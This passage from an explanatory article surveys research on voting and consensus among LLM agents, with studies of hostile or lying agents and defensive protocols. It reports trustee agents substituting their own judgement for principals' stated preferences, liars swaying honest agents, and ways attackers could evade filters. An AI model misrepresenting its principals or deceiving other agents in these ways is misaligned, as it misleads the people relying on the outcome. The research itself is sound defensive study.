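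The change differed greatly between groups of voters. Agreement with the model's default rose from 19 to 62 percent for Republicans but fell slightly, from 92 to 86 percent, for Democrats. It also rose more for low-income voters than for high-income voters. Across the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent when the agents acted as trustees.

Some principals might want a trustee. Trustees generally voted with the experts more often than delegates did on subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and water fluoridation. But if the group is counting preferences, a ballot that reflects the agent's judgement instead of the principal's wishes is still a misreport. If the agents in the apartment building followed instructions to serve their households' long-term interests, many might try to help by ranking insulation first, because the model rates it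 a sensible investment.

The voters were invented, so Fulay and colleagues could compare trustees only with the models' own predictions of how those voters would vote. Their results show how much the instructions matter, but not how much either kind of agent would differ from real people.

Such misreports can benefit a principal who has done nothing dishonest. In the weekend example from Chen and colleagues, the agents' drift toward the model's prior moved the result from 55 to 53, closer to what Bob wants (30) and further from what Alice wants (80). Together, the pair does slightly worse, because the sum of their squared distances from the result rises from 1,250 to 1,258.

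Real people may not notice the shift. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, twelve British participants helped build agents to represent them on household energy, using GPT-5 (August 2025) through Microsoft's Copilot. Each participant reviewed and corrected a written description of their preferences and tried the agent. Later, the participant and the agent separately answered the same questions about five new situations.

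Most participants thought their agents represented them well, and some felt the agents expressed their preferences better than they could themselves. Yet the agents' answers matched the participants' only some of the time, and were more decisive and much more alike. The study argues that helping to build an agent can make people trust it too much. With only twelve participants, it can't show how common this is. But if agents' ballots are similarly uniform, a vote among them could produce a clear majority when the people they represent are closely divided.

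## How do groups of AI agents decide when some are hostile?

Even agents with no reason to lie may fail to make a decision together. The simplest way to test this is to have them agree on a number that none of them cares about. Honest agents then gain nothing by misreporting, so any failure comes from hostile members or from the agents' inability to coordinate.

### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each honest agent a random whole number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one of these starting numbers. In each round, every agent proposed a number, gave the others a short reason, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if, when it stopped, all honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

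When every agent is honest, a simple program could do this in one round by having all the agents announce their numbers and adopt the lowest. The language models succeeded in only 41.6 percent of 600 such runs. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs, and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 percent. The success rate fell from 46.6 percent for groups of four agents to 33.3 percent for groups of sixteen.

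Warning agents that some of them might be hostile can prevent or delay agreement even when none are. In groups without hostile agents, adding this warning to the prompt reduced Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent and doubled the time it took to agree.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. Even one hostile agent made success much rarer. The groups often ran out of time (a loss of liveness) but seldom settled on a bad number (a loss of validity). The stopping rule probably contributed, because hostile agents can vote to continue. If they do, stopping requires votes from six of the eight honest agents when there is one hostile agent, and from all eight when there are three or four.

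Hostile agents also make the task harder in principle, because if all nine agents in a group report different numbers, nobody can tell which one is false.

The experiment used two small models from the same family, and all the hostile agents tried to prevent agreement. Each had to send the same message to everyone. An attacker that could send conflicting messages, or that wanted a particular number to win, might cause different failures.

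Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with fifteen honest agents on an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. The honest agents only had to end with the same number, whatever it was. In theory, the group can tolerate up to seven hostile agents. In one set of ten runs per condition, the honest agents agreed in seven runs when there were no hostile agents, one run when there were two, and three runs when there were four. More rounds did not reliably help. These results don't contradict the theorem, which establishes only that a suitable procedure exists, not that language models will find it when asked to cooperate.

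Anand and Pappas then added such a procedure. Before an honest agent sees the proposals, a program removes the t lowest and the t highest. If t is 1 and the proposals are 18, 20, 21, 23 and 50, the agent sees only 20, 21 and 23. With this filter, the agents agreed in nearly every run.

The filter worked even when its setting was too high. With t set to 6, the groups agreed in all ten runs whether they contained four hostile agents, two or none. Without the filter, they agreed in only six of the ten runs with no hostile agents. Hiding outlying proposals seems to help honest agents converge, as well as protecting them from attack.

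But the hostile agents were easy to filter out because they pushed toward the ends of the range and had not been told about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker could evade it by proposing numbers within the range of the honest agents' proposals.

### DecentLLMs: scoring every answer

Groups of agents more often have to choose an answer to a question. In several earlier systems, one agent acts as leader and proposes an answer, and the others vote on it. A hostile leader can waste a round, and a mediocre proposal can pass because enough agents think it better than their own. Jo and Park designed DecentLLMs to work without a leader:

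1. Worker agents answer the question independently and send their answers to a separate group of evaluator agents.
2. Each evaluator gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20. These cover whether the answer contradicts known facts, invents facts, departs from the instructions, departs from the context or contains faulty logic.
3. The evaluators exchange their scores through a broadcast protocol that delivers the same scores to all of them.
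4. Each evaluator combines the scores for each answer using the geometric median, and the answer with the highest combined score wins. The honest evaluators all have the same scores, so they all pick the same winner.

On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times. Jo and Park compare this with 64 for a leader-based vote that needs two-thirds support and 50 for one that needs a simple majority. They did not run those votes but assumed that the leader would propose roughly the worst answer that could still pass, which would be the fourth or fifth best of nine. So the advantage over a typical leader may be smaller.

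They also tested hostile evaluators, but on only one question. These evaluators gave full marks to a hostile worker's answer and zero to all the others. With eight honest evaluators and up to six hostile ones, a right answer still won. With seven hostile evaluators, the hostile worker won, even though honest evaluators were in the majority.

The geometric median limits how far a minority can move the result, but this is weak protection when every score must already lie between 0 and 20. Seven hostile evaluators that give identical scores all pull the result in the same direction, while eight honest evaluators that disagree about an answer's faults partly cancel each other out.

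Honest evaluators also make mistakes. On the same question, one wrong answer received a combined score of 83 out of 100, while two of the right answers received 80 and 56.

### CP-WBFT: trusting confident agents

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, propose giving more influence to agents that are confident in their answers. Their protocol, confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance (CP-WBFT), measures confidence in two ways. The first is to ask each agent to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 1 along with its answer. The second is to run a small classifier on the model's internal activity while it writes the answer. The classifier, trained on examples of right and wrong answers, estimates whether the new answer is right.

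Each agent then compares its confidence with its neighbours' and adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour. Finally, the group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

Zheng and colleagues tested groups of seven agents, six of which they labelled Byzantine. With the classifier, the group answered every question correctly, however the agents were connected. With stated confidence, it answered 90 to 100 percent of mathematics questions correctly, but only 20 to 40 percent of questions about whether a request was safe to answer.

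A hostile agent can easily exploit stated confidence. If eighteen agents choose one answer with confidence 0.99 and a hostile agent chooses another with confidence 1.00, all eighteen switch to the hostile agent's answer.

### Self-Anchored Consensus: judging what others send

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, remove this weakness by having each agent judge the answers it receives. Their protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus, assumes that no reliable agent has more than F unreliable neighbours, counting both hostile agents and honest ones that make mistakes. It works as follows:

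1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores theirs, ignoring any confidence they claim.
3. It looks at the neighbours' answers that scored lower than its own and discards the worst of them, up to F in total.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, then revises its own answer or keeps it.
5. The agents repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.

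Discarding messages could split the network into groups that no longer influence each other. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues require that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. Even if that agent ignores F of those neighbours, at least one still influences it.

They compared the protocol with CP-WBFT using stated confidence, and had the hostile agents always claim a confidence of 1. The table gives the share of questions on which most honest agents ended with the right answer, when every agent could communicate with every other.

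| Questions | Agents | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | 4 GPT-4o mini, 2 GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1 hostile | 49% | 78% |
| 30 common-sense questions | 4 GPT-5, 2 GPT-4o, 1 hostile | 17% | 83% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics competition | 4 Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 2 Qwen3-4B, 1 hostile | 0% | 77% |
| HMMT 2025 mathematics competition | 4 GPT-5.6 Sol, 3 hostile | 10% | 93% |

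The last row, the test with the most recent model, shows that the protocol mainly limits the damage that communication does. Each GPT-5.6 Sol agent answered every problem correctly before the agents communicated, so a plain majority vote at that point would have been right every time, by four to three. On the first set of problems, the stronger agents' accuracy fell from 81 to 78 percent during the exchange, while the weaker agents' rose from 26 to 34 percent.

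The process also requires many model calls. Each agent calls its model once at the start and twice per round, so seven agents need 91 calls for six rounds, compared with seven for a simple vote.

These methods depend on the agents' ability to recognise a good answer. An overconfident agent may discard right answers and keep its own wrong one. The hostile agents in these tests also only repeated a weak model's answers, without trying to argue well. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences against a persuasive hostile agent. Filters, including CP-WBFT and Self-Anchored Consensus, restored only part of the lost accuracy, while training the honest agents to resist persuasion restored nearly all of it. Comparing agents' reasons is at best a partial substitute for recognising a good answer. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues,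 2026) found that a filter using a small language model to compare the meaning of free-text reasons caught at most 8 percent of hostile ones, because honest agents' reasons already differ so much from one another. A filter comparing their wording caught 38 to 80 percent. Both filters wrongly flagged 5 percent of the honest reasons.

### How one agent can outweigh six

CP-WBFT succeeded with six faulty agents out of seven. This is consistent with the theorem that fewer than a third may be Byzantine, partly because the six were weaker models trying to answer correctly, not hostile agents. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo played the faulty role alongside an "honest" GPT-4o mini.

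In the mathematics test with stated confidence and a fully connected group, at least 65 percent of the "Byzantine" agents' first answers must have been right. Across all seven agents, 70 percent of first answers were right, and the one honest agent gave only one-seventh of the total.

In the tests with the classifier, only one first answer in seven was right, so the group overruled a wrong majority. But Zheng and colleagues had picked ten questions per task to separate the stronger model from the weaker one. The classifier had also learned from labelled examples how a model's internal activity differs between right and wrong answers, which gave the group information that the votes did not contain. In separate tests, it judged about 84 to 85 percent of mathematics answers correctly, so it would probably make mistakes on a longer list of questions. It also needs accurate readings of each model's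 internal activity, which somebody running a hostile agent could falsify.

A group can sometimes exceed the classical limit when the question has a right answer, even if the other agents are truly hostile. The impossibility proof for three agents relies on an honest agent receiving the same messages in two situations that require different decisions. If the agent can check the answer itself, it may be able to tell those situations apart.

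Suppose nineteen agents must find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, and seventeen of them are hostile. One of the two honest agents finds 89 and 97 and sends them to the other, which multiplies them and confirms the product. The hostile agents can send any number of false answers, but every false answer will fail the same test. If they send the right answer, it does no harm.

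This works because there is only one right answer. If several answers passed the test, hostile agents could send different ones to the two honest agents, which would then need another way to agree on one. Most questions also lack such a simple test. Evaluators' scores and confidence estimates are imperfect substitutes, so they can help a group exceed the classical limits but do not guarantee it.

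An agent's ballot in the apartment building has no equivalent test.

### Using the protocols for preferences

*Even More Deception* (2026) points out that proposed defences usually treat hostile behaviour as an outside disruption to a group that otherwise shares a goal. This leaves out groups whose members naturally want different things, as the nineteen households do. Parts of the protocols would still work for such groups, but others would do harm.

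The broadcast protocol in DecentLLMs can give all honest agents the same list of ballots. The geometric median can also combine the ballots if each agent scores the three repair plans for its household, although agents could still gain by misreporting. The five scoring criteria would be of little use because wanting a lift is neither a factual nor a logical error.

Confidence weighting would be harmful because an agent's confidence that its answer is right would become a claim about how strongly its household wants something, and the agent making the strongest claim would win. The classifier would need training examples of right and wrong preferences, which do not exist. Researchers could perhaps train one to recognise agents that knowingly misstate their instructions, but Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

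Self-Anchored Consensus would also work badly. An agent for a household that wants insulation might give low scores to the arguments for a lift and discard them, which would filter out disagreement instead of error. It might also revise its ballot to match a neighbour's more convincing one. That would bring the group closer to agreement, but the agent would no longer represent its household.

Removing extreme proposals, as Anand and Pappas do, makes sense for the monthly contribution to the repair fund but not for the three plans, because the plans have no natural order.

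These protocols would be better used to settle the factual questions that preferences depend on. The agents could first establish how long the old pipes will last and what each plan costs, then vote using a rule designed for preferences. But the households may then have a reason to lie about the facts, because an agent that wants insulation is more likely to get it if the others believe the pipes are sound.

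### Discussion before the vote

*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) stud ​ies what happens when an agent with important information lies about it. In each of 120 stories, somebody moves an object several times, and five agents must work out where it ends up. For example, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle, then back to the pantry. No agent sees every move, but together they have enough information to work out its final location.

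The agents first give a private judgement based on what they saw. They then read each other's testimony and discuss it for three rounds, judging again in private after the testimony and after each round. Exactly two agents know the object's final location from their own observations. Yan and colleagues ran every story once with all five agents honest and once with one of these two lying. They repeated this with three models from 2026: GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5.

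A majority of the four honest agents found the right location in 72.5 percent of the runs where the fifth agent was also honest, but in only 14.17 percent of the runs where it lied. In about half of the failures with a liar, a majority chose the false location. In the rest, no location got a majority. Grok 4.5 did best when everyone was honest and worst when one agent lied.

About 85 percent of the final difference between honest and deceived groups appeared as soon as the agents read the testimony, before any discussion. The three rounds of discussion then strengthened whichever view already had the advantage. The share of honest groups with a majority for the right location rose by 10.8 percentage points, and the share of deceived groups with a majority for the false location rose by 15.8 points.

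All the agents had access to the honest witness's testimony, and the others mentioned it about as often as the liar's. But they accepted the liar's version in up to 70.7 percent of their statements and the honest witness's in only about 25 percent. Some of this may have been hard to avoid, because in a third of the stories the liar invented a later move that the others may not have seen enough to rule out. If so, they could reasonably have answered "unknown", but not agreed on the false location.

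Excluding the liar after it had testified did little to help the group. In a further test with GPT-5.5, one of the two key witnesses left before the discussion. The other four agents found the right location in 93 of the 120 stories when it left without testifying, but in only 37 when it gave false testimony first. Honest agents kept believing and repeating what it had said.

Yan and colleagues also added three observers that had seen none of the events. With them in the discussion, majorities for the false location fell by 90 percent, but majorities for the right one fell too. The observers made the groups more cautious but no better at finding the truth. That caution may be worthwhile when a wrong decision would do more harm than a delay.

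An agent that consults others before deciding on its own faces similar pressure. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent answer a question after reading answers from five others, some of them instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Most models handled one or two such agents well, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. With five, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10 percent of the time. Following a majority is sensible when its members are honest and independent, but the deciding agent could not be sure that they were.

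The quality of the false arguments mattered as well as their number:

- **Ability.** More capable models were better at misleading the deciding agent. Qwen2.5 14B misled another Qwen2.5 model more than the smaller Qwen2.5 7B did, and in several tasks more than GPT-4o did.
- **Length.** A single agent did more harm with three paragraphs than with one sentence. On questions about social bias where the text made the answer clear, the longer argument lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy by about 10 percentage points.
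- **Style.** Appeals to expertise or logic lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on academic questions further than neutral arguments did. They had little extra effect on Qwen2.5 7B, so the more capable model was easier to sway in this respect.

These models are older than those in Yan and colleagues' study, but Ko and colleagues report that a reasoning model in the deciding role was similarly vulnerable.

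A voting rule can't correct this kind of influence, because the agents sincerely believe the ballots they submit. One precaution is to collect ballots before the agents talk to each other. On factual questions, though, agents may know too little at that stage to vote usefully. In Yan and colleagues' stories, no group had a majority for the right location before the testimony, and more than 75 percent of the votes were "unknown". An agent voting on behalf of a household has less of this problem, because it can ask what the household wants before it hears from the other agents. The group could therefore record a first ballot, allow discussion, and require any agent that changes its ballot to name the fact that changed its mind. For example, if six agents moved the pipes to the bottom of their rankings because one agent said the pipes would last another thirty years, the residents could see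 that claim and ask a plumber to check it.

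## What counts as a false report when preferences are written in prose?

An agent can name the fact that changed its mind only if its ballot allows written comments. Households usually state their wishes in prose, so an agent might pass on a paragraph and leave whoever counts the ballots to interpret it. But a voting rule needs a ranking, a score or a vote. The extraction step converts the written preference into one of these. A language model will often do this, because few people want to read hundreds of ballots.

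A fault model compares what an agent reported with what it should have reported. Two rankings either match or differ, but prose makes the comparison harder in four ways.

### Equal meanings in unequal words

Suppose one agent writes, "New pipes first, then insulation, and no lift." Another writes, "We could accept insulation, but the pipes matter most and a lift would be a waste." Both texts express the ranking CBA, but a classical agreement protocol compares messages character by character, so it treats them as different values. Nineteen agents with the same ranking could send nineteen different messages, and the protocol would find no agreement.

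One remedy is to compare meanings with an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts about similar things. But texts about similar things may express opposite preferences. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) gives the example of a statement that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. Changing two words reverses its stance. A standard embedding model rated the original as more similar to the reversed version (0.87) than to a text that expressed the same view in other words (0.82).

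Blair and colleagues built 875 such tests by having GPT-4o rewrite statements from real participants in online discussions and surveys. A model passed a test if it placed the text with the same stance closer to the original. Guessing would pass half the tests, but four embedding models passed only 48, 27, 8 and 6 percent. On real data, the same models predicted which of two statements a participant would prefer 58 to 65 percent of the time. They probably did better there because people who share a view often use the same words.

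### No exact input to preserve

The usual validity condition protects honest agents only when they all submit the same value. Honest agents that write prose will rarely submit identical texts, so the condition would almost always allow any decision.

The agents could instead treat the embeddings as points and require the result to lie in the convex hull of the honest ones. But a point in that region might not match any text. The region may also be too large. Xu, Ounis and colleagues, whose filters for hostile reasons appear in the previous section, found that honest agents' texts were so spread out that this condition would exclude almost nothing an attacker might write.

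Pareto-validity still makes sense once the counter has replaced every text with a ranking. But it then applies to the extracted rankings, which may differ from what the agents meant.

### Vague and conditional ballots

"Anything but the lift" fits two rankings, BCA and CBA. Under one definition, a text is false if the household's true ranking is not among those that fit it. By this definition, an agent whose household wants CBA has reported truthfully but incompletely. If the counter records BCA, the count contains a misreport even though the agent did not lie.

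Vagueness can resemble Byzantine behaviour. If the counter reads a vague ballot one way and the agent later explains that it meant a different ranking, the agent seems to have changed its ballot. A self-interested agent might be vague on purpose so that it can choose a meaning once it knows how the others voted. The counter should therefore ask for any clarification before anyone sees the totals.

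Conditional preferences cause similar confusion. An agent might want new pipes if the old ones will fail within five years, and insulation otherwise. If two neighbours disagree about how long the old pipes will last, the agent may truthfully tell one that it supports new pipes and the other that it supports insulation.

A condition can refer to another agent's ballot. Suppose agent 1 will vote for whatever agent 2 chooses, but agent 2 will vote against whatever agent 1 chooses. Each instruction is clear, but no pair of votes satisfies both, so the voting rule has no set of votes to count until one agent changes its instructions.

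### Texts that add options

A voting rule starts from a fixed list of options, but an agent writing in prose can propose one that isn't on the list, such as "Repair the worst pipes now and insulate the roof next year." The new option may be better than all the others, but the other agents have not ranked it, so whoever counts the votes must ask them or guess how they would rank it.

Adding options can also weaken the protection against false ballots. With four options, nineteen agents can guarantee Pareto-validity even if four of them are Byzantine. If one of those four proposes a fifth option and the group accepts it, the guarantee no longer holds.

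The counter must also decide whether a proposal is really new. If it lists "new water pipes" and "replace the plumbing" separately, supporters of the pipes may split their first-place votes between the two options.

A text can also contain instructions aimed at the model that reads it, which a plain ranking cannot.

### How the extraction step can decide a vote

Suppose five households must choose between the lift (A) and the insulation (B). Two of their agents prefer A, two prefer B, and the fifth writes, "B if it stays under budget, otherwise A."

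| How the counter reads the fifth ballot | Votes for A | Votes for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ignores the condition | 2 | 3 | B wins |
| It expects B to exceed the budget | 3 | 2 | A wins |
| It finds no clear preference and drops the ballot | 2 | 2 | Tie |

Every agent has told the truth, and the counter applies majority rule correctly each time. Whoever performs the extraction step has the deciding vote.

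The condition also makes the vote depend partly on a fact, the cost of insulation. The two agents that want the lift have a reason to exaggerate that cost, and the other two have a reason to understate it. A builder's quote would establish the cost better than another vote.

The counter can avoid some of these choices by working out the result under every reasonable reading. If one of the agents that prefer A had preferred B instead, B would win 4 to 1 or 3 to 2, or 3 to 1 if the counter dropped the conditional ballot, so nobody would need to know what the fifth agent meant. In the original example either option can win, so the counter has to ask the agent or wait for the quote.

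The result also depends on the form of preference the counter extracts. Suppose eleven households would accept either pipes or insulation but prefer pipes, while eight want insulation and reject pipes. Pipes win 11 to 8 if the counter extracts rankings, but insulation wins 19 to 11 if it extracts approvals. Both counts are faithful to the texts, so the group needs to choose the form before it sees the ballots.

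### Misread ballots as extra faults

The voting rule receives the same input whether an agent lied or the counter misread an honest text. In the worst case, each misread ballot therefore does as much harm as another false one. If the counter misreads e honest ballots, the earlier bound for Kemeny rankings rises from n/(n − 2t) to

n/(n − 2(t + e))

If five of 31 agents may be Byzantine, the bound is 31/21, or about 1.48. If the counter also misreads three ballots, the bound rises to 31/15, or about 2.07.

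This figure covers only the 23 honest agents whose ballots the counter read correctly. The three misread households also have true preferences, and we can include them by extending the earlier proof. Let H be the ranking with the smallest total distance to the true preferences of all 26 honest households, and K the ranking that the counter computes. Choosing K instead of H can raise the total distance for the 23 households by at most 8 × d(H, K), because eight of the counted ballots are false or misread. It can raise the total for the other three by at most another 3 × d(H, K). The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the bound becomes

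(n + 2e)/(n − 2t − 2e)

which is 37/15, or about 2.47.

| Misread ballots (n = 31, t = 5) | Bound for correctly read honest ballots | Bound for all honest households |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 2.07 | 2.47 |
| 5 | 2.82 | 3.73 |
| 10 | 31 | 51 |

These are worst cases, in which every misreading helps the attackers. Scattered errors would partly cancel out, but if one model reads every ballot, it could misread the same phrase wherever it occurs.

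Agreement without signatures requires n > 3t, where n is the number of agents and t is the number that are faulty, and misreadings do not count toward t. An agent whose text the counter misread still sends its messages correctly, so 31 agents can tolerate up to ten Byzantine senders no matter how many texts are unclear.

Even if the agents agree on the texts, two honest agents that extract the rankings for themselves could read the same paragraph differently and announce different winners. To avoid this, every author can attach a ranking to its text, or the agents can run a second agreement procedure on the extracted rankings.

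### Certifying a shared meaning

*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* describes an attempt to certify that agents agree in substance when their words differ. In the main tests, Xu, Ounis and colleagues gave 50 claims about the climate and some evidence to ten GPT-4o mini agents, two of which were hostile. Each agent had to say whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient, and explain why.

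The protocol first gives every honest agent the same list of answers. It then looks for at least 2t + 1 agents with the same verdict, which here means five, and ends in one of three ways:

- A **semantic commit** means that at least five agents gave the leading verdict for similar reasons. Five of them sign a record of the verdict and a numerical summary of the reasons.
- A **verdict commit** means that enough agents gave the same verdict, but their reasons differed too much. The signed record contains only the verdict and details of the vote.
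- An **abort** means that the group could not certify any verdict.

The protocol treats reasons as similar if their embeddings all lie within about 37 degrees of the embedding of one of the texts in the group.

Xu, Ounis and colleagues prove that comparing reasons can't let the group make safe decisions in cases where the votes alone are too close, a result they call the containment lemma. As in any plurality vote, a lead of more than t votes, here at least three, guarantees that the verdict also leads among honest agents. For a group of similar texts to guarantee the right verdict by its size alone, it must contain more than (n + t)/2 agents, here at least seven of the ten. At most three agents can then have chosen anything else, so the verdict leads by at least four votes. Any case that passes the test on reasons would therefore also pass the test on votes.

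The tests confirmed that, under these stricter conditions, the full protocol and a simple signed majority vote decided exactly the same claims. Both decided 72 percent of the claims when the hostile agents answered without seeing the honest answers, and 64 percent when they could read those answers first.

Xu, Ounis and colleagues also found a flaw in the original version of their protocol. On one claim, five honest agents judged the evidence insufficient and three judged that it supported the claim. The two hostile agents voted with the three, which tied the vote at 5 to 5. The protocol broke ties in favour of "supported", and the five reasons for that verdict were similar enough for a semantic commit. The group therefore certified a verdict that most of the honest agents had rejected.

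The protocol had required a one-vote lead for a verdict commit but no lead for a semantic commit. Requiring it for both fixed this case. The change reduced the share of claims decided from 90 to 88 percent when hostile agents could not read the honest answers, but did not reduce it when they could. A one-vote lead still doesn't guarantee the right verdict, since two hostile agents can create it.

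The size of the lead gave some indication of whether a verdict matched the honest agents' choice, but the similarity of the reasons was a worse guide than chance. A semantic commit still provides a record of the grounds for the decision.

Such a record has some use if the original texts are later deleted. An auditor who is then given an account of why the group decided as it did can compare that account with the stored summary. In a test with 350 accounts, this comparison caught 21 percent of the false ones and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the faithful ones. An ordinary cryptographic fingerprint was useless for this purpose because any change of wording changes it completely.

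### When honest texts differ more than hostile ones

Hostile agents can also give the same verdict as the majority but support it with bad reasoning. Xu, Ounis and colleagues generated 200 such texts, which cited real evidence but either overstated what it showed or substituted reasoning it did not support. They compared ways to distinguish these from 400 honest texts.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen hostile text a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect filter gives 1. A filter based on embeddings scored between 0.621 and 0.744, depending on the type of attack. A much simpler filter measures how much a text's vocabulary overlaps with the words that more than half of the other agents used. It scored between 0.865 and 0.982.

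Another advantage of the word filter is that agents without a trusted counter will all get exactly the same score for the same text. An embedding model may give slightly different numbers on different computers, and even a tiny difference can change a cryptographic fingerprint of the result.

The embedding filter failed because honest agents explained the same verdict in very different ways. In ten of the tasks, half of the honest texts lay more than 30 degrees from the centre of the honest texts, and a tenth lay more than 57 degrees away. The typical hostile text was 33 to 49 degrees away, depending on the attack. A limit wide enough to keep 90 percent of the honest texts would let in most of the hostile ones, and a stricter limit would discard many honest texts.

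Xu, Ounis and colleagues found that distance between embeddings is a poor guide, and that scores from a GPT-4o judge overlap similarly. Their conclusion that no filter can work on free text of this kind is too strong, given how well their own word filter did.

They then ran a smaller test that restricted how agents could answer. It used eight tasks and cruder attacks, so its figures are not directly comparable with those above.

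| Answer format | Median honest distance | Distance containing 90% of honest answers | Median hostile distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 words of prose | 25° | 39° | 38° |
| Fixed fields | 19° | 36° | 39° |
| Up to six words | 1° | 25° | 39° |

With short answers, the honest agents mostly wrote nearly the same thing while the hostile ones stayed as far away as before, so the typical hostile answer now lay well outside the range of most honest ones. But the group hardly needed an embedding model for these answers, because comparing the words directly would usually have been enough.

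With a tighter format, the embedding filter caught 50 percent of hostile answers, up from 38 percent. But the word filter, which has few words to check in a six-word answer, caught 50 percent, down from 81 percent.

These tests concern verdicts on factual claims, not preferences. Unusual reasons for wanting the lift don't make a household suspect. The word filter would also be a poor way to compare ballots, because "We want the lift, not the insulation" and "We want the insulation, not the lift" contain exactly the same words. Xu, Ounis and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this weakness by copying the honest agents' vocabulary and reversing its meaning, but they did not test this.

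### Generative social choice

A group can also use a language model to write options that nobody has listed. Fish, Gölz and colleagues point out in *Generative Social Choice* that the 2016 Brexit referendum offered no compromise between staying in the European Union and a clean break, so voters could not choose one even if it would have had more support. Their method turns people's written opinions into a short list of statements, called a slate, that represents the range of views.

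The method queries a model in two ways. A discriminative query asks how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement. A generative query takes a set of people and a number r, and asks for the statement whose r-th highest rating among them is as high as possible.

Suppose twelve people write about the repairs and the slate has room for three statements, so each should represent four people. The process works like this:

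1. Ask for the statement whose fourth-highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible, and add it to the slate.
2. Use discriminative queries to find the four people who rate it highest, and assign it to them.
3. Set those four aside and repeat with the others.

The result satisfies balanced justified representation, which means that each statement represents an equal share of the people. It also means that if any four people would all rate some possible statement at least 8, at least one of them must be assigned a statement that they rate 8 or higher. The same holds for any other rating and for larger groups.

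This is because all four of those people are still present at the step where the process first sets one of them aside. At that step, it can find a statement with a fourth-highest rating of at least 8. It must therefore choose a statement that does at least as well, so everyone it sets aside at that step rated the chosen statement 8 or higher.

Fish and colleagues used the process to turn 100 people's opinions on abortion policy into five statements. They then matched the statements to a new sample of 100 US residents. Of these, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

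The proof assumes that the model answers every query perfectly. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, allow for errors. They also limit the slate by its total length instead of the number of statements, so a view that nine people in ten hold can take up nine-tenths of the words. Four quantities describe the errors:

- β is the most by which a predicted rating can be wrong.
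- γ is the smallest share of the possible supporters that a generated statement attracts.
- δ is the most by which those supporters' ratings can fall short of the target.
- μ is the share of the permitted length that the model effectively searches, since models often write less than they are allowed to.

With errors of this size, a group can lose at most 2β + δ rating points from the original guarantee, and it must be 1/(γμ) times as large to qualify. Suppose ratings run from 1 to 6, β and δ are both 1, γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.9. A group that needed ten members with perfect queries now needs fourteen. If all of them would give some statement a 6, at least one of them will get a statement they would rate 3 or higher.

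The prediction error counts twice because the model may undervalue the statement that the group wants and overvalue the one it gets. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no method using such queries can guarantee a loss smaller than 2β + δ. A group can use their process without knowing the sizes of the errors in advance, but it needs them to tell how much protection it has.

Those sizes are hard to measure. Boehmer and colleagues tested their system on drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving an American city. For their system, 5 to 19 percent of the alternative statements they checked revealed a group that the slate had failed to represent, compared with 13 to 68 percent for simpler methods. But GPT-4o, rather than people, rated the slates. It used a more elaborate prompt than the system had, and its ratings correlated only weakly with the system's. The same model can evidently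 give quite different answers about what a person wants when the prompt changes.

Neither version covers people who lie. The original assumes that queries return true ratings, and the extension allows for misreadings of a text but not for false statements in it. Even a model that read a false statement perfectly would predict the wrong ratings.

The four people keep their guarantee whatever the other eight write, as long as the four are honest and the model reads the texts correctly, because the argument depends only on their own ratings. Four liars could still get one of the three statements to express a view that nobody holds.

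This protection disappears if the group has to choose a single statement, because the original process then selects the one with the highest minimum rating. An agent in the building could make the lift win by giving every other plan the lowest possible rating, as long as everyone else rated the lift above that. Generative social choice is therefore better suited to drawing up a list of options than to making the final choice.

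Researchers have only begun to work out how voting theory should handle prose. *Social Choice with Text* (Grandi, Bredereck and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research agenda for using text-processing algorithms to design and analyze procedures for collective decisions. Generative social choice is an example of design. A problem for analysis would be how much a misreading can affect who wins under a given rule.

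### Structured or free-text ballots?

A ranking of a fixed list avoids most of these difficulties, because every honest counter reads it the same way and the earlier theorems apply to it directly. Structured ballots don't remove the incentive to lie, however, and they move the extraction step from the counter to the agent, which has to turn its household's wishes into a ranking. The agent is probably better placed to do this, because it can ask the household questions, and the household can quickly check a ranking of three plans.

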